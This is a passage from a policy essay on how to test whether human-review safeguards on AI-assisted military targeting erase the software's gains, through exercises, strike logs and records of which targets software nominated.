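If the three cells hit 40, 100 and 90 real targets, the safeguards preserve 83 percent of the gain. If the cell with safeguards hits only 45, they preserve 8 percent, and the argument that safeguards cancel the gain is close to right. The share could exceed 100 percent when weapons are scarce and the checks stop the cell from wasting them. Organisers should therefore repeat the test with few weapons and with many, and report fixed and mobile targets separately. They should also count civilian sites struck, targets that escaped and losses to enemy fire.

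The exercise would need to have the cells work through the night while a commander demands more targets. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress in a hierarchy. An exercise without that pressure would probably make both the software and the safeguards look better than they are.

Exercises can't measure strategic harm, or how often real campaigns involve targets that need a fast decision. Klare reports that the White House's accounting for Iran lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Factories do not move, but the other two groups could include bunkers and vehicles, so the list does not show what share of the targets needed a fast decision.

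A force could use logs to check whether review causes it to lose targets. For each target, the logs would record when the software nominated it, when review began and ended, when a weapon became available, when the crew fired, and whether the target was still there. If approved targets usually waited three hours for an aircraft, a half-hour review could have taken place during that wait. If launchers often left during review, the force could count how many it lost and shorten the required review for launchers alone.

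The logs would also have to record which targets came from software. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. A military cannot calculate the software's benefit, or how much of it a safeguard would take away, unless it knows which strikes involved AI.
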